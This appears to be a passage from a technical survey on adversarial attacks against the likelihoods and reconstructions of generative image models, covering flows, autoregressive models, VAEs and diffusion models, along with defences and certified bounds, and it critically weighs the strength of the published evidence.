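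These results depend on the attack being strong enough, and one pair of figures suggests it wasn't always. The hybrid model for bedrooms scored 4.7 at ε = 1 but 4.6 at ε = 2. The larger budget includes every change the smaller one allows, so the attack at ε = 2 missed at least some of the worst perturbations. Pope and colleagues report no restarts and no gradient-free attacks on the hardened models, so masked gradients are possible.

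They also report no likelihood-raising attacks on these models. Training on attacked images could make such attacks easier, because it moves density towards images with unnatural grain. Standard Glow scored the adversarial model's samples about as badly as attacked photographs, so that model evidently learned the grain. A detector may still raise false alarms under the hybrid model, whose average score goes from 3.6 to 4.7 after a change of one grey level. We can't say how often without knowing the spread of the clean scores.

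### When a flow can no longer be inverted

A flow's likelihood formula requires the network to map each image to its own noise vector, but rounding can break this requirement on a computer. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a layer that multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After eight such layers, the outputs for inputs 1 and 2 differ by only 10^−8. Single-precision numbers near these outputs are about 1.5 × 10^−8 apart, so the computer can no longer reliably distinguish the two inputs, and inverting the layers magnifies any rounding error by 10^8. The volume term is still finite, at eight times the logarithm of 0.1, so the program returns a likelihood as usual, but the densities are no longer guaranteed to integrate to one.

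Behrmann and colleagues proved that the inverse of a coupling layer that only shifts values can magnify errors by at most a fixed factor. Layers that also scale values, as in RealNVP and most versions of Glow, have such a limit only within a bounded range of inputs. Training keeps the inverse stable only near the training data.

They then took a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, mapped 10,000 images from each of several other data sets to noise and back, and counted how often the result was infinite:

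| Images | Glow | Residual Flow |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Places (scenes) | 24.9% | 0% |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0% |
| Random noise, three kinds | 100% | 0% |

Residual Flow limits how much each layer can stretch or squeeze distances, which guarantees a stable inverse. The zero for SVHN makes a numerical fault an unlikely explanation for the earlier finding that house numbers score higher than photographs. The result for random noise casts doubt on the likelihood-raising attack, which starts from such images. Pope and colleagues used a different trained Glow model, so the 4.2 may be a valid likelihood, but they did not check whether the model could reconstruct the image.

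Flows trained on photographs are also vulnerable. Behrmann and colleagues ran PGD on flows trained on CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels, using reconstruction error instead of NLL as the objective. The images had only 32 levels per colour, and the attack could move each value by at most half a level. Dequantization noise covers the same range, so any of the perturbed images could have occurred in training. The reconstructions still broke down completely for a flow with ordinary scaling and for one whose scale factors stayed between 0.5 and 1. Residual Flow remained stable, but memory limits restricted the attack to a rough approximation of its inverse.

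This may explain some of the extreme scores on CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues ruled out numerical underflow and noted that 10^16 is far below the largest single-precision number. But single precision keeps only about seven significant digits, so a flow can lose precision long before its values exceed the representable range. Pope and colleagues also found that the scores were more stable when they computed the determinants by LU decomposition instead. Separating real fragility from numerical error would require inverting every attacked image, which neither group did for attacks on the likelihood.

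The same fault affects flows that restore images. Hong, Park and Chun (2022), in *On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, traced corrupted pixels in sharpened and brightened pictures to exploding inverses on unusual inputs. Replacing the scaling layers with splines largely fixed the problem. Stability need not reduce performance much. On CIFAR-10, Behrmann and colleagues' shift-only flow scored 3.55, compared with 3.51 for the flow with scaling.

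### Autoregressive image models

Autoregressive models have no inverse that could explode in this way, but attackers can manipulate their likelihoods too. *PixelDefend* (2017) proposed using PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, to detect images altered to fool a classifier. The attacks in its tests targeted only the classifier. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) began by confirming that the detector works on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. With the threshold at 4.68 bits per dimension, it caught 99.7% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones.

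They then used PGD to minimize a sum of two terms, one for fooling the classifier and one for PixelCNN's NLL. The new images still fooled the classifier, the detector caught none of them, and PixelCNN assigned them higher likelihoods than the original photographs. This likelihood-raising attack came more than a year before that of Pope and colleagues. Because it started from real photographs, it doesn't show whether PixelCNN can be made to assign high likelihood to noise.

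Whether gradients help depends on how the model represents pixel values. *PixelDefend* found that following the gradient made the likelihood worse. Its network outputs 256 separate probabilities per value, so the probability doesn't change smoothly as the value changes. Uesato and colleagues used a version that outputs a smooth curve over all values, and gradient steps worked. A failed gradient attack on a model that outputs separate probabilities is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

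Random noise raises the average bits per value about as much for autoregressive models as for flows. When Li and Kluger randomly moved every value in CIFAR-10 images up or down by one grey level, the average rose from 2.92 to 4.01 for PixelCNN++ and from 2.80 to 3.98 for Sparse Transformer. The random choice of direction adds one bit of information per value, so a model that stored the image and the noise separately would also need one more bit. Most of the rise may be legitimate, although Li and Kluger regard it as brittleness. Training with noise helped only a little. Their own network went from 2.91 to 3.99 without it, and from 3.20 to 3.91 with the variant that resisted noise best.

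Nobody seems to have published a PGD attack that lowers the likelihood an autoregressive image model assigns to an image. Such an attack would show how much further a worst-case perturbation can lower the likelihood than this noise does.

### The large flows of 2025 and 2026

Flows lost popularity for image generation because they scaled badly. This changed with TarFlow in 2025. According to *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026), TarFlow shifts and scales each part of an image by amounts that a transformer predicts from the parts before it. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) extends TarFlow and reports competitive results on ImageNet at 64, 128 and 256 pixels.

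Nobody seems to have published an attack on the likelihoods of these models, although the separate literature on flow-based anomaly detectors may contain relevant tests. Their design gives reasons to expect that they could be either robust or vulnerable. *The Coupling Within* (2026) explains that TarFlow adds a little Gaussian noise to its training images, which should make it less sensitive to faint noise. But random noise rarely points in the worst direction, so this protects much less than training on attacked images. TarFlow also scales values by predicted amounts, so Behrmann and colleagues' argument about scaling seems to apply, although they did not study autoregressive flows. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still lists numerical instability among the obstacles to using flows for images.

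TarFlow computes its likelihood exactly, so a test would need only PGD with perturbations limited to one or two grey levels, random perturbations of the same size for comparison, and a check that the model can reconstruct each attacked image.

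## Attacks on variational autoencoders, and certified bounds

A VAE compresses an image into a short latent code and decodes an approximation of it, whereas a flow with a stable inverse reproduces any image exactly. An attacker can therefore also make a VAE output a different picture. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, give the example of a harmless-looking contract that turns into another contract when a VAE compresses and restores it. Most work on attacking VAEs is about such changes to the output, which also matter for large image generators that contain an encoder. Much less is about the likelihood.

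### What the attacker optimizes

Let z be a latent vector drawn from the encoder's output q(z | x) for an image x, and g(z) the decoded image. The main attacks are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{match a target's code:}\quad & \min_{\delta}\ \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z \mid x')\big)\\
\text{match a target's reconstruction:}\quad & \min_{\delta}\ \|g(z_\delta) - x'\|_2\\
\text{maximum damage:}\quad & \max_{\delta}\ \|g(z_\delta) - g(z)\|_2\\
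\text{lower the ELBO:}\quad & \min_{\delta}\ \text{ELBO}(x+\delta)\\
\text{change the code directly:}\quad & \max_{\|\eta\| \le \rho}\ \|g(z+\eta) - g(z)\|_2
\end{aligned}$$

Here x′ is a target image, z_δ is a latent vector drawn for the attacked image, and δ must stay within the budget ε. Some attackers penalize the size of δ instead of setting a fixed limit.

An attack that matches a target's code needs gradients only through the encoder. Attacks that match a target's reconstruction, or that cause maximum damage without a target, also need gradients through the decoder. The likelihood-lowering attack for VAEs reduces the ELBO, although part of the drop may come from the encoder's error. An attacker who directly changes the code is tampering with a stored or transmitted file, so the budget ρ is unrelated to what people can see in the input. Condessa and Kolter cite *LatentPoison*, a 2017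 paper on latent-space attacks, among the earlier attacks on generative models.

### Which attack is strongest

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle introduced attacks on VAEs in 2016. According to Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, Tabacof's team matched latent codes on MNIST and SVHN, judged the results by eye, and found a linear trade-off between distorting the input and reaching the target. Kos and colleagues attacked both the codes and the outputs of VAEs combined with GANs, and counted how often a classifier misclassified the latent vector. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, cite all three papers in calling latent-code matching the best-performing attack.

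Measurements by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues only partly support this. For each pair of original and target, they ran the attack with 51 different penalties on the size of δ. They plotted the attacked input's distance from the original against its reconstruction's distance from the target, with both axes scaled from 0 to 1. The area under this curve is small if small changes to the input bring the output close to the target.

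An attacker can always blend the original gradually into the target. If the model reconstructs every blend well, this gives a straight line and an area of 0.5. An area far above 0.5 therefore suggests that the attack failed to find even this simple option, so a high area is weak evidence of robustness. The table gives averages over 20 pairs from each of MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. DRAW is a VAE that generates an image in steps and can use an attention mechanism to work on one part at a time.

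| Model | Matching the code | Matching the output |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Against the two plain VAEs, matching the code was clearly better than matching the output only on MNIST. On faces, matching the output was slightly better, with an area of 0.27 versus 0.31 for the fully connected model. Against DRAW with 16 steps, matching the code mostly failed.

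Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that repeated steps and attention both make DRAW more resistant. But with the stronger attack for each model, going from 1 to 16 steps raises the area only from 0.19 to 0.26 without attention and from 0.33 to 0.47 with it. Most of the apparent benefit of the extra steps came from using an attack that did not suit the model.

None of their attacks reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input. In 2021 Kuzina and colleagues came closer when they attacked NVAE, a deep VAE, on images of faces. When they matched the target's top two latent variables, the attacked inputs had an MS-SSIM of 0.97 with the originals. The reconstructions of those inputs scored 0.65 against the target's reconstruction and only 0.25 against the original's. They also took on features of the target such as its pose, hairstyle and smile.

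### Why small changes move the output so far

Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, calculate the directions in which an encoder is most sensitive. If a small change δ moves the image, the latent vector moves by an expected squared distance of

$$\delta^T G\,\delta, \qquad G = J_\mu^T J_\mu + J_\sigma^T J_\sigma$$

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and standard deviation that the encoder outputs. The best ℓ2 attack follows the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue λ and moves the latent vector by ε√λ. If λ were 400, a change of 0.5 would move it by 10, although each coordinate of the prior has a standard deviation of only 1. In experiments on digits, clothes and faces, a single step along this eigenvector was enough to ruin the reconstructions.

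Khan and Storkey attribute this sensitivity to gaps in the latent space. The reconstruction term of the ELBO favours narrow encoder distributions, while the KL term pulls them towards the prior. Together they leave regions where hardly any training images are encoded. The decoder has not learned what to output there, so a code in a gap can decode to anything.

To test this, they trained 50 VAEs on MNIST and 50 on FashionMNIST, with KL weights from 0.01 to 10. Larger weights reduced λ, which fits their explanation. But a larger weight also brings all codes closer together, which would reduce λ even if gaps played no role. Their plots of damage against step size may also exaggerate the differences between models, because the attack as written multiplies the step by λ. The same step-size setting therefore changes the image more on a more sensitive model.

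They also report that heavier weights make the encoder about equally sensitive in all directions, citing a fall in the entropy of the eigenvalues. This is weak evidence, because entropy is highest when eigenvalues with a fixed sum are all equal.

Gaps cannot explain targeted attacks, which by design end near the code of another real image, where the decoder works well. In 2022 Kuzina and colleagues proposed an explanation that covers both cases, namely that the attack moves the latent vector to a place that is improbable *for this image*. They compared the probabilities of two latent vectors given the clean image, using a ratio in which the unknown p(x) cancels:

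$$\log\frac{p(z_1 \mid x)}{p(z_2 \mid x)} = \log p(x \mid z_1) + \log p(z_1) - \log p(x \mid z_2) - \log p(z_2)$$

For the clean code z₁ and the attacked code z₂, this ratio fell on MNIST after they corrected the attacked codes with the defence described below.

Camuto and colleagues' theory, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, considers the encoder and decoder together. A VAE's output is random and changes at least slightly with any input, so a robust VAE can't be one whose output stays exactly the same. They instead require that

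$$P\big[\,\|g(z_\delta) - g(z)\|_2 \le r\,\big] > c$$

for a chosen tolerance r and probability c. The robustness margin is the largest ℓ2 budget for which this holds. Camuto and colleagues approximate the margin of a trained model, assuming that the attack changes only the encoder's mean. Willetts and colleagues similarly argue that vulnerability depends both on how far the input can move the code and on how strongly the decoder reacts. Noisier codes should help with the decoder's part, because it then has to map nearby codes to similar images.

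### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence, the β-VAE, multiplies the KL term in the training objective by a weight β above 1. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues found that on FashionMNIST, attacks moved the latent codes less when β was larger. But the reconstructions of attacked images were still closer to the target than to the original. Raising β from 1 to 10 also increased the NLL on clean images from 233.9 to 250.6 nats.

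Smaller movements of the code can be misleading here. The average KL term, which is an upper limit on how much information the code carries about the image, fell from 15.1 to 3.9 nats. The codes of different images are then closer together, so a small movement can be enough to turn one into another.

Willetts and colleagues penalize the total correlation, which measures how strongly the latent coordinates depend on each other, in a variant called β-TCVAE. They found the penalty most useful in VAEs with several layers of latent variables. Without it, adding more layers, up to five, gave no robustness. Kuzina and colleagues re-ran β-TCVAE with a single layer in 2022 and saw no consistent improvement over an ordinary VAE.

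Their own defence leaves training unchanged and corrects the latent vector at test time by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method of sampling through a chain of random steps. The chain starts from the encoder's output for the attacked image. Each step gives the latent vector a random push, follows the gradient of log p(x + δ | z) + log p(z) for a while, and then accepts or rejects the result. The chain eventually settles on latent vectors that make the attacked image likely. Since that image still looks like the original, the corrected reconstruction should too.

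Kuzina and colleagues prove a bound on how far the corrected distribution can be from the encoder's output for the clean image. They measure this by total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If $q^{(t)}$ is the distribution after t steps of the chain, this distance is at most

$$\text{TV}\big(q^{(t)},\,p(z \mid x+\delta)\big) + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)} + o\big(\sqrt{\|\delta\|}\big)$$

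The total variation (TV) term shrinks as the chain runs longer. The square root measures the encoder's error on the clean image, and the remainder is negligible only for very small changes. TV never exceeds 1, so the bound is useless when the encoder's error on the clean image is above 2 nats.

The experiments are therefore more informative than the proof. Kuzina and colleagues attacked 50 images from each data set, with ten random starts per image and 50 PGD steps. The ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 are fractions of the pixel range, equal to about 26 and 51 grey levels, far more than the 8 grey levels used in the attacks on CIFAR-10 flows. "Similarity" is the MS-SSIM between the reconstructions of clean and attacked images, and "accuracy" is the accuracy of a classifier applied to the latent vector.

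| | Clean reconstruction error | Similarity, ε = 0.1 | Similarity, ε = 0.2 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VAE | 579 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| MNIST, β-VAE | 824 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, β-TCVAE | 828 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, VAE with MCMC | 478 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| FashionMNIST, VAE | 814 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
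| FashionMNIST, β-VAE | 1,021 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| FashionMNIST, β-TCVAE | 980 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| FashionMNIST, VAE with MCMC | 764 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

MCMC did best against these attacks. The claim by Kuzina and colleagues that it does not worsen performance on clean inputs holds only for reconstructions. Clean classification accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.76 on MNIST, from 0.78 to 0.56 on FashionMNIST, and from 1.00 to 0.42 for the digits in a coloured version of MNIST. They had trained the classifier on uncorrected codes, so retraining it on corrected ones might recover some of the loss. The defence is also slow, since they ran chains of up to 1,000 steps.

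The β-VAE and β-TCVAE differ from an ordinary VAE only in their training, so any attacker who follows the trained model's gradients already takes the defence into account. The attacks on MCMC in the table did not take the MCMC defence into account. In the separate test described earlier, the attacker who did so had more difficulty, possibly only because of masked gradients.

Khan and Storkey try to fill the gaps in latent space without a heavier KL weight, using a method called mixup. They blend two training images and their codes in the same random proportion α:

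$$x_m = \alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)x_j, \qquad z_m = \alpha z_i + (1-\alpha)z_j$$

A penalty then trains the encoder to map x_m to z_m and the decoder to map z_m back to x_m. This lowered λ on MNIST and FashionMNIST. But the paper tests it only by moving images along the five most sensitive directions, which is much weaker than an attack that searches for the worst change over many steps. The paper illustrates reconstruction quality with examples, which can't show whether the likelihood got worse. It may have, because the model now has to learn to reproduce images of two half-transparent digits on top of each other, which are not real digits.

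### A proved floor for the ELBO

Condessa and Kolter prove a lower limit for the ELBO that holds for every perturbation within the budget, using interval bound propagation. Each unit of the network gets a lower and an upper limit in place of a single value. To pass the limits through a layer with weights W, they separate the positive weights W₊ from the negative weights W₋:

$$\overline{Wv} = W_+\overline{v} + W_-\underline{v}, \qquad \underline{Wv} = W_+\underline{v} + W_-\overline{v}$$

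where the bars above and below mark the upper and lower limits. Suppose two pixels can each be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and a unit subtracts one from the other. Its upper limit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and its lower limit is −0.2. Running the network only on the darkest and brightest versions of the image would not be enough, since both give exactly 0 here. Some of the paper's formulas, read literally, take this shortcut, but its rules for single layers are valid.

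The proof follows the path of an image through the VAE:

1. The encoder turns the pixel intervals into intervals for the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each latent coordinate.
2. The KL term for one coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). This function is convex in μ and in σ², so its largest value is at the ends of the intervals.
3. For a fixed draw of the random noise, the latent vector is μ plus σ times the noise, so it also lies within known intervals.
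4. The decoder turns these into intervals for each pixel of the reconstruction.
5. The largest possible reconstruction error takes, for every pixel, the widest gap between the attacked input and its reconstruction.

Subtracting both the worst-case KL term and the worst-case reconstruction error gives the lower bound. This bound is usually too low, because there may be no single perturbation that produces both. Interval bounds also ignore how units depend on each other. If two units both copy a pixel that can vary over a range of 0.2, and a third unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the computed interval is −0.2 to 0.2.

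Condessa and Kolter train the VAE to maximize this floor. The table gives test averages, and each floor holds for the training budget in its row. The scores depend on a fixed level of pixel noise in the decoder, so they are comparable only within a data set.

| Training budget ε | MNIST, clean ELBO | MNIST, floor | CIFAR-10, clean ELBO | CIFAR-10, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28.36 | – | −76.13 | – |
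| 0.01 | −32.35 | −36.06 | −92.74 | −111.55 |
| 0.02 | −33.97 | −39.21 | −97.39 | −132.14 |
| 0.05 | −36.78 | −44.39 | −105.17 | −193.91 |
| 0.1 | −43.41 | −54.49 | −138.55 | −296.52 |

They also ran PGD on ten digits with ε = 0.1. The ordinary VAE's ELBO fell from −28.28 to −113.97, while the model trained at ε = 0.1 fell only from −41.31 to −50.06. The latter's attacked score is close to its average certified lower bound of −54.49, so the bound appears fairly tight on MNIST, though the two figures come from different sets of images.

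The model trained at 0.01 fell from −31.10 to −59.08 under the same attack. It achieved about three quarters of the improvement with about a fifth of the loss on clean digits. However, it has no reported certificate at ε = 0.1, and a stronger attack might do more damage.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. At ε = 0.1, the floor is 158 below the clean ELBO, compared with 11 on MNIST, and the model's samples become blurry. The blurring may mean that training is approaching a trivial solution, in which the encoder always returns the prior and the decoder always outputs the average image. Such a model has a KL term of zero and an output that no attacker can change, so an attack lowers its ELBO only by moving the pixels further from the average image. It would be a useful baseline, like the uniform model for flows, but Condessa and Kolter do not report it.

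The floor also holds for the log-likelihood, but it does not limit attacks that raise the likelihood. Condessa and Kolter have to estimate the ELBO by sampling because it is an average over random noise, so a strict certificate for a single image would need to allow for sampling error.

### A proved limit on the reconstruction

Barrett and colleagues certify the reconstruction instead of the ELBO. They build the encoder and decoder from layers that cannot stretch distances by more than a set factor, and multiplying these factors gives a Lipschitz constant for each network. If the decoder's constant is a, the constant of the encoder's mean is b, and the encoder's standard deviations are fixed at σ, then the robustness margin is at least

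$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-c)\Big(\frac{r}{a}\Big)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}$$

This holds for every input, and the designer can calculate it before training, whereas Condessa and Kolter's lower bound has to be computed for each image after training.

In tests on MNIST, Barrett and colleagues used r = 8 and c = 0.5. With a = b = 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the formula gives a margin of 0.22 in the ℓ2 norm, or about 2 grey levels per pixel if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 784 pixels. With a = b = 10, the margin is 0.05. They also derive a second bound that is sometimes better, but not for these values.

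The tolerance of 8 is very loose. If pixels run from 0 to 1, it allows every pixel of the reconstruction to change by 73 grey levels. Erasing a typical digit is a change of only about 9 on the same scale as the tolerance. With c = 0.5, nearly half of the random draws may exceed even this tolerance. A VAE could therefore meet the guarantee while its reconstructions become unrecognizable.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the models' true robustness margins with maximum-damage attacks, and the estimates were always above the certified values. On average, VAEs with limited Lipschitz constants also had larger estimated margins than a standard VAE. Only constants between about 5 and 10 were useful, because smaller ones harmed the reconstructions too much and larger ones made the models no more robust than a standard VAE. The Lipschitz-limited encoders also spread their codes far beyond the prior,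 so decoding random draws from the prior worked poorly unless training gave the KL term more weight.

The decoder's constant also limits an attacker who changes the code directly, since a change of size ρ in the code can change the decoded image by at most aρ. Condessa and Kolter's lower bound does not apply to this attack, because it assumes that the code comes from an image within the budget.

Lipschitz constants could provide a floor for the ELBO as well, although Barrett and colleagues do not derive one. With σ fixed and the same noise draw, the distance between the input and its reconstruction grows by at most k = (1 + ab)‖δ‖, and the encoder's mean moves by at most b‖δ‖. For a decoder with Gaussian pixel noise of standard deviation σ₀, the ELBO therefore falls by at most

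$$\frac{2k\bar{R} + k^2}{2\sigma_0^2} + b\,\|\delta\|\,\|\mu\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b^2\|\delta\|^2$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average distance between the clean image and its reconstruction. For a = b = 5 and ‖δ‖ = 0.22, k is 5.7, more than half the size of a typical digit. This floor would probably be much lower than one from interval bounds, which take into account how the network responds near each particular image.

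## Attacks on diffusion and energy-based models

An attack on a diffusion model's likelihood can target either the ELBO or the probability-flow ODE. The ODE is more direct because it gives the likelihood rather than a bound on it, but the attacker has to differentiate through dozens of network evaluations.

### Differentiating through the ODE

With x₀ for the image, x₁ for the noise at the end of the path and $\tilde f$ for the right-hand side of the ODE, the log-likelihood is

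$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_1(x_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot\tilde f(x_t,t)\,dt$$

The divergence in the integral is a sum of 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image, and computing it exactly takes about as many network evaluations. The usual shortcut is to draw a vector z of random signs and compute zᵀJz, where J is the Jacobian of $\tilde f$. Because the signs are independent, the terms with off-diagonal entries of J average to zero, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the divergence.

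The solver replaces the continuous path with a limited number of steps. Each step is ordinary arithmetic on the network's outputs, so backpropagation through all the steps can compute the gradient of the final score with respect to each pixel. The divergence contains derivatives of the network, so its gradient contains second derivatives.

Arvinte and colleagues used 21 solver steps with four slope evaluations each for the attack, then scored the results with 1,001 steps. They report that each attack iteration took about 34 seconds and 48 GB of memory on one graphics card, so an attack with their maximum of 500 iterations would take nearly five hours. A simpler solver with the same running time overestimated the likelihood of attacked images by twice as much as theirs did.

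### Six attacks that raise the likelihood

Serrà and colleagues found that likelihood falls as images become more complex, but they did not use an attack to look for exceptions. Arvinte and colleagues looked for them by attacking a pretrained diffusion model of CIFAR-10. They measured complexity by PNG file size in bytes per colour value, which is about 1 for random noise.

The table shows one example per attack. Bits per dimension are calculated by dividing the log-density in nats by ln 2 and subtracting the result from 7. The constant is 7 because the pixels run from −1 to 1.

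| Image | What the attacker can change | Log-density per dimension | Bits per dimension | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test image | – | 2.33 | 3.6 | 0.80 |
| Nearby attack | A test image, by 7.65 grey levels | 3.49 | 2.0 | 0.78 |
| High-complexity attack | The same, with a reward for fine detail | 2.18 | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| Reverse-integration attack | The noise x₁ of a test image, by 0.16 per value | 6.69 | −2.7 | 0.40 |
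| Random-region attack | An image of noise, by 20 grey levels | 1.27 | 5.2 | 0.83 |
| Prior-only attack | The same, raising only log p₁(x₁) | 0.92 | 5.7 | 0.86 |
| Unrestricted attack | A grey image, by any amount | 3.72 | 1.6 | 0.60 |

The reverse-integration attack changes the noise vector and runs the solver backwards to get an image. It doesn't limit how much the pixel values can change, and it mostly produced smooth patterns with little colour. In one case it turned a vehicle into the silhouette of a cat. The high-complexity attack rewards high spatial frequencies as a differentiable stand-in for PNG file size.

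Across 20 images, no attack produced an image with both high likelihood and high complexity. Arvinte and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate is robust against such attacks. They add that subtracting complexity from the score, as Serrà and colleagues proposed, would make it safe for uses such as detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

### Why this is weak evidence of robustness

The likelihood was not stable under small changes to the image. An attack that stayed close to the original image improved its score by 1.7 bits per dimension, or about 5,100 bits for the whole image, while its compressed size fell by only 2%.

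Subtracting complexity does not cancel this change. Serrà and colleagues' score is NLL minus compressed size, and lower values count as more normal. The test image scores −2.8 bits per dimension. The nearby attack lowers this to −4.3 and the high-complexity attack to −3.2. A more normal score is harmless for a genuine photograph, but an attacker could try the same on an out-of-distribution image.

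The searches also missed much more probable images. A single-colour image, which Arvinte and colleagues scored without any optimization, reached a log-density of 7.55 per dimension. The unrestricted attack could have found that image but stopped at 3.72 in the example. In another test, a stronger reward for fine detail raised both the likelihood, from 2.49 to 2.64, and the compressed size, from 0.837 to 0.853, so the run with the weaker reward had missed an image that was better on both measures. Because the attacks missed images like these, their failure to find an image that is both complex and probable is weak evidence that none exists.

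The results on noise don't show whether the diffusion model is more robust than Glow or the attack on it was weaker. Pope and colleagues brought a noise image to 4.2 bits per dimension under Glow with a budget of 8 grey levels. The random-region attack on the diffusion model reached only 5.2 in the example, although it had a budget of 20 and started from fainter noise. This attack sometimes diverged, and its designers suspected masked gradients.

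The highest log-densities, 6.69 and 7.55, raise a different problem. An 8-bit image can't have a probability above one, so its score can't be below 0 bits per dimension, which corresponds to a log-density of 4.85. The same limit applies to the average density over all the continuous images that round to one 8-bit image. Values above this limit mean that either the solver's estimate is wrong or the model has a spike of density much narrower than one grey level. Adding dequantization noise before scoring would show whether these images keep their high likelihoods.

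All six attacks raise the likelihood, whereas the most dramatic failures of flows came from attacks that lower it. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023) defines a likelihood-lowering attack on diffusion models but describes the density as impractical to compute, so it maximizes the training loss instead. That loss is related to the ELBO and can rise even if the likelihood hardly falls.

### Why a denoiser must not ignore the perturbation

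*Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) adapts adversarial training to diffusion models. A classifier should be invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when the image changes slightly. A denoiser that estimates the noise in an image should instead be equivariant, meaning that when the noise changes by δ, the estimate also changes by δ.

The reason is how the model recovers the clean image. During training, the noisy image is $x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t n$, where n is random noise and a_t and b_t depend on the noise level. If the network estimates the noise as $\hat n$, the estimated clean image is

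$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat n(x_t,t)}{a_t}$$

With a_t = 0.8 and b_t = 0.6, a pixel with a clean value of 0.5 and noise of 1 has a noisy value of 1.0. An attacker who adds 0.1 to the noise raises the noisy value to 1.06. If the network still predicts noise of 1, the estimated clean value becomes 0.575, and the perturbation appears in the estimated image. If it predicts 1.1, the estimate remains 0.5. The estimated clean image is therefore invariant to the perturbation exactly when the noise estimate is equivariant to it.

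Briglia and colleagues add a penalty for deviations from this rule to the usual loss:

$$\big\|\hat n(x_t,t) - n\big\|^2 + \lambda_t\,\big\|\hat n(x_t + b_t\delta,\,t) - [\hat n(x_t,t) + \delta]\big\|^2$$

To choose δ, they start from a random perturbation and take one signed gradient step that increases the change in the network's output. This isn't quite the worst case for the penalty, which is also large when the output changes too little. The allowed perturbation shrinks as the image becomes cleaner. Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same work, *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, that large perturbations of cleaner images could merge separate modes of the data. Training takes about 2.5 times as long as usual.

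The penalty predictably removes some real detail, because a model that treats every small difference between noisy images as noise will also remove the differences that are real.

### From synthetic data to photographs

Briglia and colleagues first used three datasets drawn from known distributions. Two were three-dimensional, one on a tilted plane and one in three Gaussian clusters. For the third, they fitted a 25-dimensional subspace to 32 × 32 butterfly images and sampled new images from it, so they could measure exactly how far each generated image was from the subspace.

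When the three-dimensional training data contained heavy noise or outliers, the standard model's samples strayed from the true distribution. Training for invariance made the samples diverge, while training for equivariance kept them close to the true distribution. The standard and equivariant models did about equally well on clean butterfly images, but the equivariant models did much better when 90% of the images had added noise, whether the perturbation δ was adversarial or random.

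However, distance from the subspace doesn't measure variety, so a model that always generated the same butterfly could get a perfect score. These experiments also didn't compare the model's density with the true one, which would have been easy with three Gaussian clusters.

On photographs, they measured FID (lower is better) against clean images, even when the training images were noisy. The larger noise level, σ = 0.2, is 40% of the standard deviation of CIFAR-10's pixel values.

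| Training images | CIFAR-10, standard | adversarial | CelebA, standard | adversarial | Bedrooms, standard | adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.2 | 28.7 | 3.5 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 57.1 |
| 90% noisy, σ = 0.1 | 58.1 | 24.7 | 54.9 | 14.5 | 53.8 | 44.1 |
| 90% noisy, σ = 0.2 | 102.7 | 24.8 | 96.0 | 16.5 | 95.9 | 44.3 |

Adversarial training again helped with noisy data on all three sets, including bedrooms at 256 × 256 pixels. It also helped on ImageNet at 64 × 64, but lowered the FID only from 97.6 to 83.8 at the smaller noise level and from 129.4 to 80.3 at the larger one.

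Adversarial training performed well on clean butterfly images, but on clean photographs it multiplied the FID by four to six. Briglia and colleagues call this increase slight and attribute it to smoother backgrounds and the loss of fine detail. The adversarially trained models scored better after training on noisy images than on clean ones, so the penalty was probably too strong for clean data. A weaker penalty smooths images less but also removes less noise.

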